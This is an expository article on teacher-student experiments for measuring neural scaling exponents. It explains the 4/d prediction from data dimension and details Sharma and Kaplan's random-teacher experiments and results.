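# Teacher-student experiments for measuring neural scaling exponents

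## Scaling exponents and what a teacher network adds

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule for how a neural network's error shrinks as the network, its training set or its training time grows. Over wide ranges the rule is usually a power law, whose exponent determines how much the error falls when scale increases by a given factor. Teacher-student experiments measure this scaling exponent on artificial tasks. A teacher, usually a neural network with fixed random weights, produces the correct answers, and student networks of various sizes learn to reproduce them. Because experimenters design the task, they can change one property at a time and check whether the exponent changes as theory predicts.

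A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and N counts them. D counts the training examples. The loss measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. For numerical outputs it is commonly the mean squared error. For classification or next-word prediction it is the cross-entropy, which grows when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The test loss L is the average loss on examples that played no part in training. With ample data, the law for model size reads

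L(N) = c · N^(−α_N),

and with an ample model the law for data has the same form, with D in place of N and α_D in place of α_N. Taking logarithms gives log L = log c − α_N · log N. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the law is therefore a straight line with slope −α_N, and c sets only its height. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured α_D for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found that better architectures and optimisers lowered the line without changing its slope. If that holds, the exponent belongs mostly to the task, and engineering can do little about it.

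Small differences in the exponent have large consequences:

| | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in N (or D) that halves the loss | 4× | about 5,800× |
| Growth that cuts the loss by a tenth | 1.2× | 3.7× |
| Loss remaining after tenfold growth | 32% | 83% |

The exponents in both columns are realistic. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) quotes model-size exponents of about 0.5 for image classification and 0.076 for language models. At an exponent of 0.08, a network of 10 million parameters would have to grow to 58 billion to halve its loss.

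### Why real data blur the exponent

Measuring α_N cleanly requires enough data that even the largest network does not overfit, and many public datasets are too small for that. When a network overfits, it memorises quirks of its training examples. Its training loss keeps falling while its test loss stalls or rises, so the test loss no longer follows a power law in network size. Sharma and Kaplan had this problem on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Even their smallest networks showed a gap between training and test loss, which left no clear way to put an error bar on the exponent. Dataset size also limits measurements of α_D. Hestness and colleagues trained on subsets of each dataset that roughly doubled in size and spanned a factor of 100 to 1,000. With an exponent of 0.08, a thousandfold increase in data lowers the loss by only 42%, and slight curvature can distort an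 estimate based on so small a drop.

Text and photographs also contain randomness that no model can predict. Many different words can follow the same opening of a sentence, so even a perfect language model has a cross-entropy above zero. This minimum is the irreducible loss, L∞, and including it changes the law to L = L∞ + c · D^(−α_D). Nobody knows L∞ directly for natural data. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) projected how much data and computing various tasks would need, using accuracy targets chosen from expert feedback and earlier estimates of the irreducible loss.

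When the loss has a floor L∞, the slope at any point on the log-log curve is −α_D · (L − L∞)/L. Where the floor makes up half the loss, a true exponent of 0.5 looks like 0.25, and halving the loss appears to take 16× as much data instead of 4×. Fitting a constant along with the exponent helps, but the result depends on what the constant represents. On German-to-English translation, Hestness and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to networks of two fixed sizes and got exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When they instead used the best network size for each amount of data, as practitioners do, the exponent was 0.13. The constant in the fixed-size fits represented the network's limited capacity, but the shape of such a curve can't distinguish limited capacity from noise in the data.

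Another difficulty concerns the intrinsic dimension d of the data, the main candidate for explaining exponents. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, but natural images occupy a very small part of the space of all such lists. Photographs of one clock hand at different angles have an intrinsic dimension of one, however many pixels they contain, because the angle alone determines the picture. Researchers call the surface on which the data lie the data manifold. Halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples on this surface takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 4 times for d = 2 and about 33,000 times for d = 15. Sharma and Kaplan use this kind of reasoning to predict that α_N is about 4/d.

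On real data, d has to be estimated, and the estimates vary widely. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2020) estimates d from how the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as images are added. This gives about 15 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 35 for CIFAR-10. Sharma and Kaplan cite a value of about 8 for CIFAR-10, estimated from the internal activations of a trained classifier. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, since a classifier can discard information its task does not need. But 4/d is 0.5 for d = 8 and 0.11 for d = 35, so whether the prediction passes a test can depend entirely on the choice of estimator. Sharma and Kaplan also tested their estimator on cases where d was known. It was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and less reliable beyond that, where its estimates were usually too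 low.

### The teacher, the student and online training

Hestness and colleagues pointed out that they could not control the distribution of their data or make sure that any network they trained could represent the true function behind it. An experimenter can do both in a teacher-student experiment.

The teacher is a fixed function that gives the correct output for any input. The student is the network under study, and it is trained only on inputs and the teacher's outputs. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) analysed a simple version in which the teacher is a network with one hidden layer of M units. Each input is a list of independent draws from a normal distribution, and its label is the teacher's output, sometimes with random noise of known size added. The student has the same form but with K hidden units, and it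 is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the labels. The test error is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs over all possible inputs.

With a teacher network, the irreducible loss is known. Under squared error, a noiseless teacher has an irreducible loss of exactly zero, so the loss should follow a straight line on log-log axes, with no constant to fit. If the student instead has to match the teacher's probabilities under cross-entropy, the irreducible loss is the entropy of those probabilities, which the experimenter can compute and subtract. Label noise adds a known amount to the irreducible loss, but it can also leave a residual error that is easy to confuse with it. Goldt and colleagues found that, for students with at least as many hidden units as the teacher, the error tended to zero without noise. With noise, the error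 levelled off above zero even when measured against the teacher's clean outputs, at a value roughly proportional to the noise variance times the learning rate (the step size of training). A smaller learning rate lowers this residual error, but no training procedure lowers the irreducible loss.

A teacher also lets the experimenter set the nominal dimension by choosing how many input coordinates vary. Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension inside their trained students and usually found it a little below the number of inputs. Either their estimates were too low, or a random teacher does not make full use of every input.

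Online training, in which every batch consists of freshly generated examples, eliminates overfitting because the student has no fixed set to memorise. The student's loss on each new batch, measured before the weights change, is an estimate of its test loss. Online training suits measuring α_N because only computing time limits the supply of data. Measuring α_D requires a fixed training set, so the experimenter draws D examples and trains a large student on those alone. The teacher is still useful, because D can be as large as the computing budget allows and the test set can be large enough to make sampling error negligible.

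The size of the student relative to the teacher also matters. A task is realisable when the student could copy the teacher exactly. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) treats this case separately from unrealisable rules. The task is realisable for Goldt and colleagues' students with K ≥ M, which suits their question of how surplus parameters affect the error. Realisability would spoil a measurement of α_N, however, because a student that can already reach zero loss gains nothing in principle from further growth. Experimenters who want a long power law in N therefore make the teacher much larger than the students. Imperfect optimisation remains a problem in every case, and fresh data does not fix it.

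Theory is most complete for students in the kernel regime. When a network is extremely wide and starts from suitably scaled random weights, each weight has to move only a tiny amount for the output to fit the data. The features computed by the hidden layers stay almost unchanged, and training only finds the best weighted sum of them. This is linear regression on fixed features, and it is equivalent to a kernel method, which predicts the output at a new point from its similarity to the training points. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) uses linear teachers and students of this sort because their loss can be derived from the spectrum, the eigenvalues that measure how much the data vary along each feature. Networks of ordinary width generally do change their features during training, which is called feature learning, so an exponent proved for kernels is only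 a conjecture for these networks until an experiment checks it.

### Ground truth and distillation

The word "teacher" has another, now more familiar meaning in machine learning. In distillation, engineers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one to get most of its ability with less compute. The larger model was itself trained on real data, and it makes mistakes. A student that copied it perfectly would copy those mistakes, so its loss on real test data would stay above the lowest achievable loss.

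In a scaling experiment, the teacher's outputs are correct by definition because the task is to reproduce them, even if the teacher is a random network that maps twenty numbers to one number and computes nothing useful. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, define the teacher as the one who holds the ground truth and generates the data from which the student must recover it. The same definition applies in *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026), where the labels have zero entropy once the teacher and the inputs are known. Physicists often ask how closely the student's weights approach the teacher's, but a scaling experiment needs only the loss, and two networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function.

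### Origins of the method

The teacher-student setting came out of statistical physics in the late 1980s. In lecture slides, Krzakala credits it to Carnevali and Patarnello (1987), Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989), and Gardner and Derrida (1989). The original problem was the perceptron, a single unit that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. A teacher perceptron labels random patterns, and the student has to find the teacher's rule. In *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, Biehl (2021) shows in a simplified limit that with continuous weights, the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples per weight, an exponent of 1. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the error drops abruptly to zero at a critical number of examples, so there is no exponent to measure.

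Computer scientists were running scaling experiments on synthetic tasks at about the same time. In 1988 Ahmad and Tesauro, in *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained perceptrons on the majority function, which is 1 when more than half of the inputs are on. This function acts as a teacher because it can label any pattern the experimenter draws. With 25 inputs, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of training patterns, faster than any power law. They also tried to measure how the number of patterns needed grows with the number of inputs, but estimating that exponent from a log-log plot was "very error prone" because their data covered only one factor of ten. Instead, they guessed that the relation was linear, trained with three, five and seven patterns per input, and confirmed that the failure rate stayed about constant as the number of inputs grew.

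According to Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), finite-dimensional models typically give an α_D of 1/2 or 1, and there was little theoretical understanding of other values. But in 2017 Hestness and colleagues had reported values between 0.07 and 0.35 on real tasks, using about 50 years of GPU time. By 2020 researchers had found power laws in model size for language models across at least five orders of magnitude. Spigler and colleagues meanwhile measured α_D for kernel methods, finding about 0.4 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and used random functions as teachers to explain such values. In 2020 Sharma and Kaplan used the physicists' set-up to study how loss scales with model size. They trained students on random teachers with a chosen number of inputs and compared α_N with the dimension. Bahri and colleagues then studied α_D. Their teacher-student results followed the prediction from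 the dimension, but they called the relationship "less clear" for standard image datasets.

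## Predicting the exponent from the dimension of the data

The prediction that α_N is about 4/d comes from the study of approximating complicated functions with simple pieces, a subject older than neural networks. The method divides the input space into small cells and fits a simple formula in each. More parameters allow more and smaller cells, which reduces the error. The dimension d determines how fast the cells shrink as their number grows.

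### Counting cells

Suppose the teacher's inputs fill a d-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1. Cutting the cube into N equal cells of side s gives N · s^d = 1, so

s = N^(−1/d).

With 100 cells, the side is 0.1 when d = 2 but 0.63 when d = 10.

Sharma and Kaplan start with the simplest student, which gives one constant output in each cell. No two points in a cell are further apart than its diagonal, s√d. If the teacher is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the student's error is therefore at most λs√d. The squared error is then at most λ²s²d, and substituting for s gives a loss that falls as N^(−2/d).

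A student that fits a sloping plane in each cell does better. Near any point, a smooth function equals its value there, plus a term proportional to the distance, plus a curvature term proportional to the distance squared. The plane takes care of the first two terms and leaves an error proportional to s². Squaring that error gives s⁴, so

L(N) ∝ N^(−4/d).

*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) works out the one-dimensional case by joining the function's values at the two ends of each cell with a straight line. At a distance x into a cell of width s, the line misses the function by about f″ · x(s − x)/2, where f″ is the second derivative, so the average squared error is (f″)² s⁴/120. Doubling the number of cells halves s and cuts this error by a factor of 16, which gives an exponent of 4.

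A plane in d dimensions needs d + 1 coefficients, so the student has more parameters than cells. But the ratio of parameters to cells stays fixed as the student grows, so it shifts the line on the log-log plot without changing the slope.

To apply this to neural networks, Sharma and Kaplan make two substitutions. First, they treat a ReLU network with N parameters as a fit with about N planes, because ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, make the network's function piecewise linear. They count parameters because a deep ReLU network can have far more linear pieces than parameters but cannot adjust the pieces independently. Second, they replace the number of input coordinates with the data's intrinsic dimension d, assuming that the network maps its data onto a d-dimensional surface and fits the function there. They call this step a conjecture.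 In some scientific problems, d is known in advance. For example, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, a 2026 particle-physics paper, identifies d with the number of degrees of freedom of the interaction.

### Where the 4 comes from

The 4 is a product of two 2s. One comes from fitting planes, which leaves an error proportional to s², and the other from squaring the error. If the student fits polynomials of degree k and the loss is |error|^p, the same argument gives

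α_N ≈ (k + 1)p/d.

For ReLU students k = 1, and the exponent is 2p/d. Sharma and Kaplan found this relationship by varying p with a teacher of dimension about 7. Comparisons between papers need to account for the error measure. *Precision Machine Learning*, for instance, uses root-mean-square error, for which the same theory predicts 2/d. A student with an exponent of 0.25 in root-mean-square error has an exponent of 0.5 in mean squared error.

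Cross-entropy also gives 4/d, although it contains no explicit square. Let f_i be the teacher's probability for option i and f_i + δ_i the student's. The student's excess cross-entropy, the part above the irreducible loss, is

Σ f_i · log( f_i / (f_i + δ_i) ) ≈ −Σ δ_i + ½ Σ δ_i² / f_i.

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the δ_i add up to zero and the first term vanishes. The excess loss is therefore quadratic in the error, just like the squared loss. The argument is weaker when f_i is very small, because dividing by it magnifies the error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) proves a quadratic bound if the student's probabilities all stay above a fixed positive minimum. It also generalises the argument to functions of any smoothness, with smaller exponents for rougher functions.

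The value of k depends on the architecture. Many current language models use gated linear units, which multiply a ReLU-like gate by a second linear function of the input. The product is quadratic, so k = 2 and the predicted exponent for squared error is 6/d. Queiruga trained ReLU and gated networks of up to 50 neurons on a smooth function of one variable. The root-mean-square error fell with exponents of 2.13 for the ReLU networks and 3.08 for the gated ones, against predictions of 2 and 3. On a function of two variables, the exponents were 0.91 and 1.55, against predictions of 1 and 1.5. But on a dataset of Californian house prices with eight input variables, both exponents were 0.09. Gating helps only if the function is smooth enough for the extra curvature to matter, and perhaps only if training finds the better fit. Queiruga's smooth examples are a clear exception to Sharma and Kaplan's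 expectation that architecture would affect the exponent only through d.

### Why 4/d is a minimum

The derivation puts an upper limit on the loss of the best student of each size. The loss may fall faster than N^(−4/d), so the prediction is really

α_N ≥ 4/d.

The two sides are about equal when the teacher is generic, meaning that it depends on all d variables in a complicated way and curves by a similar amount everywhere. The error in every cell is then close to the maximum. Zhao and Ren show that for a fixed grid of cells, no bound that holds for all functions of the given smoothness can be better by more than a constant factor. They prove this by constructing a function with an error that large from a smooth bump scaled to the size of a cell.

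If the teacher has a simple structure, the exponent can be well above the bound. A linear teacher is the extreme case, because one plane fits it exactly and the loss drops to zero. Sharma and Kaplan's main example is a teacher that adds two separate functions, one of the first three inputs and one of the other three. The data have six dimensions, which suggests an exponent of 4/6. But a student can use half of its parameters for each function and add the results. Each half only has to divide a three-dimensional space into cells, so the exponent is 4/3. In general, the largest group of interacting variables sets the exponent, and the students in their experiments followed this pattern.

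Very deep networks can beat the bound for a different reason. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) proves that the approximation exponent can be twice the usual one if depth grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) covers smoother functions, and its rate for those with two orders of smoothness corresponds to 8/d in squared error. These constructions store information about many cells in the digits of a few weights. The 2018 paper shows that the weights must then change discontinuously as the target function changes, which makes it doubtful that gradient-based training would find them. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) adds that the weights need rapidly growing precision, and that the advantage disappears when network size is measured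 in bits instead of parameters. For students of ordinary depth and precision, 4/d is still the sensible exponent to expect with a generic teacher.

A measured exponent can still fall below 4/d. The bound shows that good weights exist, but an optimiser can fail to reach them, especially in larger students.

Because 4/d is the minimum exponent, a measured exponent gives only a lower limit on the dimension, d ≥ 4/α_N. For the language-model exponent of 0.076, the dimension is at least 53. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a bound of 2/d for the same losses, under which this exponent corresponds to a dimension of 26. The paper treats such figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, since a measured exponent also reflects imperfect optimisation and limited data.

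### The same argument for data

For dataset size, the spacing between training examples corresponds to the cell side. If D examples cover a d-dimensional surface evenly, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). Bahri and colleagues use this to prove a bound on the loss, assuming that the student matches the teacher exactly on every training example and that the teacher, the student and the loss all change at a limited rate. The two networks agree at the nearest example, so at the new input they can differ by at most a constant times the distance. The loss is therefore at most a constant times D^(−1/d).

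The proven lower bound on the exponent is 1/d, and the conjectured value is 4/d. At d = 8, halving the loss would take 256 times as much data with an exponent of 1/d and 4 times as much with an exponent of 4/d.

The choice of loss explains part of the gap. The theorem allows any loss that changes at a limited rate, but for squared error the same reasoning gives an exponent of 2/d. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example has this exponent. Its predictions form steps, which get smaller with more data but no smoother.

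An exponent of 4/d rather than 2/d requires the student to join the examples with accurate straight lines, so that its error shrinks as the square of the spacing. Fitting the labels exactly doesn't guarantee this. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter, an AI safety digest that summarised the theory, gave a counterexample in which the training inputs are the whole numbers and every label is 0. A flat line fits perfectly, but the true function might be a wave that crosses zero at each of those points. Once the examples are close together compared with the waves, straight lines between neighbours follow the function well, and the squared error falls as D^(−4/d). Bahri and colleagues expect trained networks to behave this way in the typical case, but do not prove it.

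Statisticians have proved that this rate is possible for other methods. *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) cites a result that, for exact labels on the unit cube and functions with m orders of smoothness, the best achievable worst-case error is proportional to (log D / D)^(m/d), and a spline (a smooth piecewise polynomial) achieves it. With m = 2, the squared error has exponent 4/d, apart from the logarithm. Whether a trained neural network does as well as a spline remains open.

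The prediction α_D ≈ 4/d depends on exact labels. With noisy labels, the classical rate for squared error is D^(−2m/(2m+d)), as quoted in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (Belkin and Rakhlin, 2018). For m = 2, this changes the exponent from 4/d to 4/(4 + d), which lowers it from 1 to 0.5 at d = 4 but only from 0.2 to 0.17 at d = 20. *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (DeVore and colleagues, 2025) shows that the noiseless rate returns as the noise goes to zero. A test of α_D ≈ 4/d in low dimensions therefore needs a noiseless teacher.

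### Four regimes

In both arguments, the loss depends on how finely the cells or the examples cover the data. Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited regime. It applies to model size when data are plentiful, and to dataset size when the model is much larger than the dataset. If the quantity that grows is already the larger of the two, the behaviour changes:

| | Resolution-limited | Variance-limited |
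|---|---|---|
| More data | Large model, D much smaller than N; α_D about 4/d | Small model, D much larger than N; exponent 1 |
| More parameters | Ample data, N much smaller than D; α_N about 4/d | Little data, very wide model; exponent 1 in width |

In the variance-limited regime, the loss approaches a limit that the other resource sets, and the exponent describes how fast it closes the remaining distance. Take a small student and keep adding data. With infinite data, it would reach some loss L(N). With D examples, each training gradient is an average over a random sample, so it differs from its infinite-data value by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/D. This error shifts the trained weights slightly. To first order, the shift raises the test loss as often as it lowers it, and over many random datasets the effect averages to zero. The second-order effect depends on the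 square of the shift, which does not cancel and whose average is proportional to 1/D. Hence

L(D, N) − L(N) ∝ 1/D.

The dimension and the architecture affect the constant but not the exponent. The argument requires the result of training to vary smoothly with the data, which Bahri and colleagues do not prove for small-batch training.

Similarly, as a network gets wider and approaches the kernel regime, its predictions fluctuate randomly around their infinite-width limit with a variance proportional to 1/width. A deep network's parameter count grows roughly as the square of its width, so an exponent of 1 in width means α_N = 1/2. In a linear model, each parameter is one feature, so α_N = 1.

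To see these exponents, Bahri and colleagues had to use networks that were very small or very large relative to the dataset. They measured the exponent for dataset size by training networks of about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets. They measured the exponent for width by training networks up to 11,585 units wide on only 100 examples and subtracting the computed infinite-width loss. The exponents were close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and loss functions. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* finds that the 1/width correction holds early in training, but that after long training the width exponent depends on the task.

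The resolution-limited and variance-limited regimes can give the same exponent. A resolution-limited exponent of 4/d equals 1 at d = 4 and 1/2 at d = 8. The variance-limited exponent can also be 1, or 1/2 for α_N in deep networks. Measuring the exponent at several values of d distinguishes the regimes, because only the resolution-limited exponent changes with d.

### What the exponent costs

If L ∝ N^(−4/d), halving the loss takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters. The table compares this with the staircase fit (2/d) and the gated networks (6/d):

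| Dimension d | α_N = 4/d | Growth in N to halve the loss | With 2/d | With 6/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2× | 4× | 1.6× |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4× | 16× | 2.5× |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32× | 1,024× | 10× |
| 53 | 0.075 | about 9,700× | about 95 million× | about 460× |

High dimension also makes the power law hold over a wider range of network sizes. Suppose the law holds from a starting loss down to a final loss, perhaps where the loss reaches the noise in the data. The largest network that follows the law is then (starting loss / final loss)^(d/4) times the size of the smallest. For a hundredfold drop in loss, this ratio is 100 at d = 4, 10,000 at d = 8 and 10 billion at d = 20.

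This may explain why language models follow a power law over five orders of magnitude in size. At d = 53, a network with 100,000 times as many parameters has cells only about 20% smaller along each side, and the loss is unlikely to behave irregularly over so small a change in resolution.

In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, the journal version of their paper, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) checked the prediction with random teachers. A noiseless teacher has no loss floor, so they chose an arbitrary loss of 0.006 and estimated how large a student had to be to reach it. Each added dimension multiplied that size by about 1.6 under cross-entropy and 2.3 under squared error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sizes for low-dimensional teachers came from extrapolating the fitted power laws; even the smallest students were already below the chosen loss. If α_N is proportional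 to 1/d, those fits will produce the predicted pattern almost automatically.

The power law could also end before the loss reaches any floor. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data might be shaped something like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. A student can ignore the thin directions while its cells are larger than the pancake's thickness. Once the cells are smaller, the student has to divide up the thin directions too to keep improving, so d rises and the exponent falls.

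## The standard experiment with random teacher networks

Sharma and Kaplan tested α_N ≈ 4/d with an experiment that needs only small networks and random numbers. Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, then adapted it to measure scaling with dataset size.

### Building the teacher

The teacher is a fully connected ReLU network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 600 units, and either two outputs for cross-entropy ([20, 600, 600, 2]) or one for squared error ([20, 600, 600, 1]). Sharma and Kaplan drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs to the layer, and set the biases to zero.

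They varied the input dimension k by setting 20 − k of the 20 inputs to zero and drawing the others independently and uniformly between −1/2 and 1/2. They ran the experiment for every k from 2 to 19, using the same teacher for all k under a given loss. Differences between values of k therefore don't come from a change of teacher, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the exponent varies between random teachers. It would be better to draw several teachers for each loss.

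For cross-entropy, the two outputs are logits, which softmax turns into the probabilities of two options. The students learned from the teacher's exact probabilities. Sampling one option from those probabilities for each input would lead to the same best student but add noise to every training step.

### Training the students

The students are also fully connected ReLU networks, with n units per hidden layer. A student of shape [20, n, n, 2] has n² + 24n + 2 parameters, so widths of 25 to 90 give roughly 1,200 to 10,000 parameters. Sharma and Kaplan used two hidden layers for squared error and tried two, three and four for cross-entropy. When students of different depths had the same parameter count, they included only the best performers in the fit. Two hidden layers did best when there were more than five live inputs.

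When k is small, counting all of the student's parameters in N distorts the slope. Most of the input weights connect to inputs that are always zero, so they have no effect, and they make up a larger share of a narrow student than of a wide one. For k = 2 and widths from 20 to 80, N grows by a factor of 9.4 but the useful weights grow by a factor of 13.2, which makes the fitted exponent about 15% too high. Giving the student only k inputs avoids the problem.

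Training is online. The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with this schedule:

| Training steps | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200,000 | 200 | 0.01 |
| 200,000 to 220,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 220,000 to 240,000 | 4,000 | 0.001 |

Each student sees 140 million examples, more than half of them in the last 20,000 steps. The larger batches reduce the noise in each gradient, and the smaller learning rate lets the weights settle. Sharma and Kaplan chose the schedule after scanning a grid of learning rates and comparing cosine, linear and stepped schedules. The same learning rate worked for all student sizes, but the shape of the schedule mattered.

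They ran ten trials and kept the nine with the lowest losses. Discarding the worst run is reasonable because the theory concerns the best student of each size, and a failed run mostly reflects the optimiser. A straight-line fit to log L against log N then gives one α_N for each k.

### Why the teacher must be larger than the students

The teacher has about 373,000 weights, some 40 times as many as the largest students. The linear model that Bahri and colleagues solved exactly explains why it is so much larger. The teacher in that model is a weighted sum of S fixed features, and the student can use P combinations of the same features. With unlimited data, the student's loss is the part of the teacher that its features can't express. This loss shrinks as P grows and reaches zero when P = S, where the task becomes realisable. On log-log axes the loss curve is straight only while P is much smaller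 than S, and then it bends downwards.

A nonlinear student as wide as its teacher could in principle copy every weight. Gradient descent may not find the copy, and then the loss levels off at a value that depends on the training schedule. Either way, the slope near the teacher's size no longer measures how the error depends on resolution, so a size scan should stop well before that size.

A dataset-size scan instead needs a student large enough to represent the teacher, because a smaller one ends up in the variance-limited regime. Bahri and colleagues therefore gave their linear student all S features, so that only the number of examples, D, limited it. Its loss is positive for any D below S and goes to zero as D grows.

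Realisability also limits how far this scan can extend. In the linear model, S noiseless examples are enough to determine all S weights exactly. For a network teacher, the same counting suggests that the labels could determine the teacher once D is comparable to its number of weights, although training might not find the solution. A clean α_D of 4/d can be expected only for smaller datasets.

### Estimating the dimension of what a student has learned

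A teacher with k live inputs may not depend on all of them in a complicated way, so Sharma and Kaplan also measured the dimension inside the trained students. They passed 12,000 inputs through each student and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer. Each input gives a point in n-dimensional space, and the points lie on a d-dimensional surface if the student has mapped its data onto one.

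Principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main directions of variation in data, doesn't work for this purpose because it only finds straight directions. Points spread evenly over the surface of a ball have two degrees of freedom, but they extend equally far along three axes, so the method would find three dimensions.

Sharma and Kaplan instead used the two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN. For each point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the second nearest. The ball of radius r₂ around the point has exactly one other point inside it. If the density of points is roughly constant over this small ball, that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is μ^(−d). So

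P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d).

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope −d. The density cancels, so the method works even if some parts of the surface have many more points than others.

The second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest for a quarter of points in two dimensions, but for only one point in 1,024 in ten dimensions. The median ratio of the two distances falls from 1.41 at d = 2 to 1.07 at d = 10, so the estimate depends on smaller differences between distances as d grows.

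The method also has biases that more data won't easily remove. Points near the edge of a cube have neighbours on fewer sides, which makes the estimate too low. In high dimensions, most points are near an edge. With 19 inputs, 86% of them lie within a twentieth of a side length of some face, compared with 19% for two inputs. Sharma and Kaplan found that the estimate was often too high on a torus, a doughnut-like surface without edges, and suggest that curvature brings points closer together than they would be in flat space. The estimate also depends on the number of neighbours used. In one teacher-student example, it was 9.15 with two neighbours, 8.88 with 16 and 8.19 with 128.

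Sharma and Kaplan point out that the edge bias might help their theory. Sparse regions near the edge of the data lower the measured dimension, and they also contribute little to the loss, so the student doesn't need to model them precisely. The errors in d and 4/α_N could then have the same sign.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension can also return a number when the data have no surface to measure. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. The inputs are a finite set of points that symmetry maps onto one another, so their intrinsic dimension is undefined. The estimators still returned a plausible value once the points were slightly perturbed. The fitted power-law exponent looked stable for any one problem size but differed by half between sizes. The same estimators passed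 a control test on a torus. Random teachers with continuous inputs do have a dimension to measure, as the torus does, but the result is a reason to test an estimator on data similar to the experiment's before trusting it.

### Exponents for 2 to 19 inputs

If the theory holds and the teacher uses all its inputs, 4/α_N should equal both k and the measured dimension. These are some of the results:

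| Live inputs k | 4/α_N, cross-entropy | Measured d, cross-entropy | 4/α_N, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.89 | 1.89 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 2.94 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.03 |
| 7 | 7.71 | 6.68 | 6.70 |
| 10 | 8.06 | 8.85 | 7.68 |
| 13 | 10.88 | 11.14 | 10.48 |
| 16 | 12.60 | 12.83 | 12.52 |
| 19 | 13.28 | 13.74 | 14.43 |

The predicted dimension, 4/α_N, is close to the measured dimension d. For cross-entropy, the best straight line through all 18 values of k is d = 4.08/α_N. For squared error, it is d = 3.9/α_N + 0.71. With four or more inputs, 4/α_N and d differ by no more than about 15% under cross-entropy.

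The match with the number of inputs is worse. The fitted lines are k = 5.6/α_N − 1.57 for cross-entropy and k = 5.28/α_N − 0.59 for squared error. (Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Kaplan give the cross-entropy slope as 5.48.) A slope above 4 means that the loss falls faster than it would if the teacher used every input fully. The bound α_N ≥ 4/d allows this, and α_N was above 4/k for 16 of the 18 values of k under cross-entropy and 17 of 18 under squared error.

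The largest failure is for cross-entropy with k = 2, where the predicted α_N is 2 and the measured value is about 1. Losses there were around one in a million, and Sharma and Kaplan suspect that optimisation or numerical precision ends the power law in their students. With squared error, the measured value for the same k is 1.94, so the theory is probably not at fault.

At the other end of the table, the exponent barely changes. Between 16 and 19 inputs, 4/α_N rises by only 0.7 under cross-entropy and 1.9 under squared error. The measured dimension is also well below k in this range, which Sharma and Kaplan attribute partly to random networks not being complicated enough functions of their inputs. Their teachers, for example, are ReLU networks without biases, so doubling all the inputs exactly doubles the outputs, and the teacher is linear along every ray from the origin. A student could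 therefore divide up only the k − 1 dimensions of possible directions. That would fit the squared-error results for four to six inputs, where 4/α_N is about one less than k. But Sharma and Kaplan also tried teachers with random biases and saw no significant change, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The students may also be too small to show their final exponent in high dimension. With 19 inputs, growing a student from 1,000 to 10,000 parameters shortens each side of its cells by only 11% and roughly halves the loss. A slope measured over such a short range may not hold for larger students.

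The measurements of 4/α_N and d are also not fully independent, because both come from the same trained students. A student that has not yet resolved the teacher's weaker directions would have a lower measured dimension and a larger exponent. This is consistent with Sharma and Kaplan's theory, in which d is the dimension the student uses. But it makes d partly a result of training, and k is the only dimension the experimenter fixes in advance.

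### Vetting the teachers

To get teachers that use their inputs more fully, Sharma and Kaplan generated many and kept the least linear one. They scored each teacher as follows:

1. Choose one input, vary it across its range and hold the others at random values.
2. Fit a straight line to the teacher's output along this slice and compute R², the share of the output's variation that the line explains. An R² of 1 means the slice is perfectly straight.
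3. Do the same for every input and average the scores.
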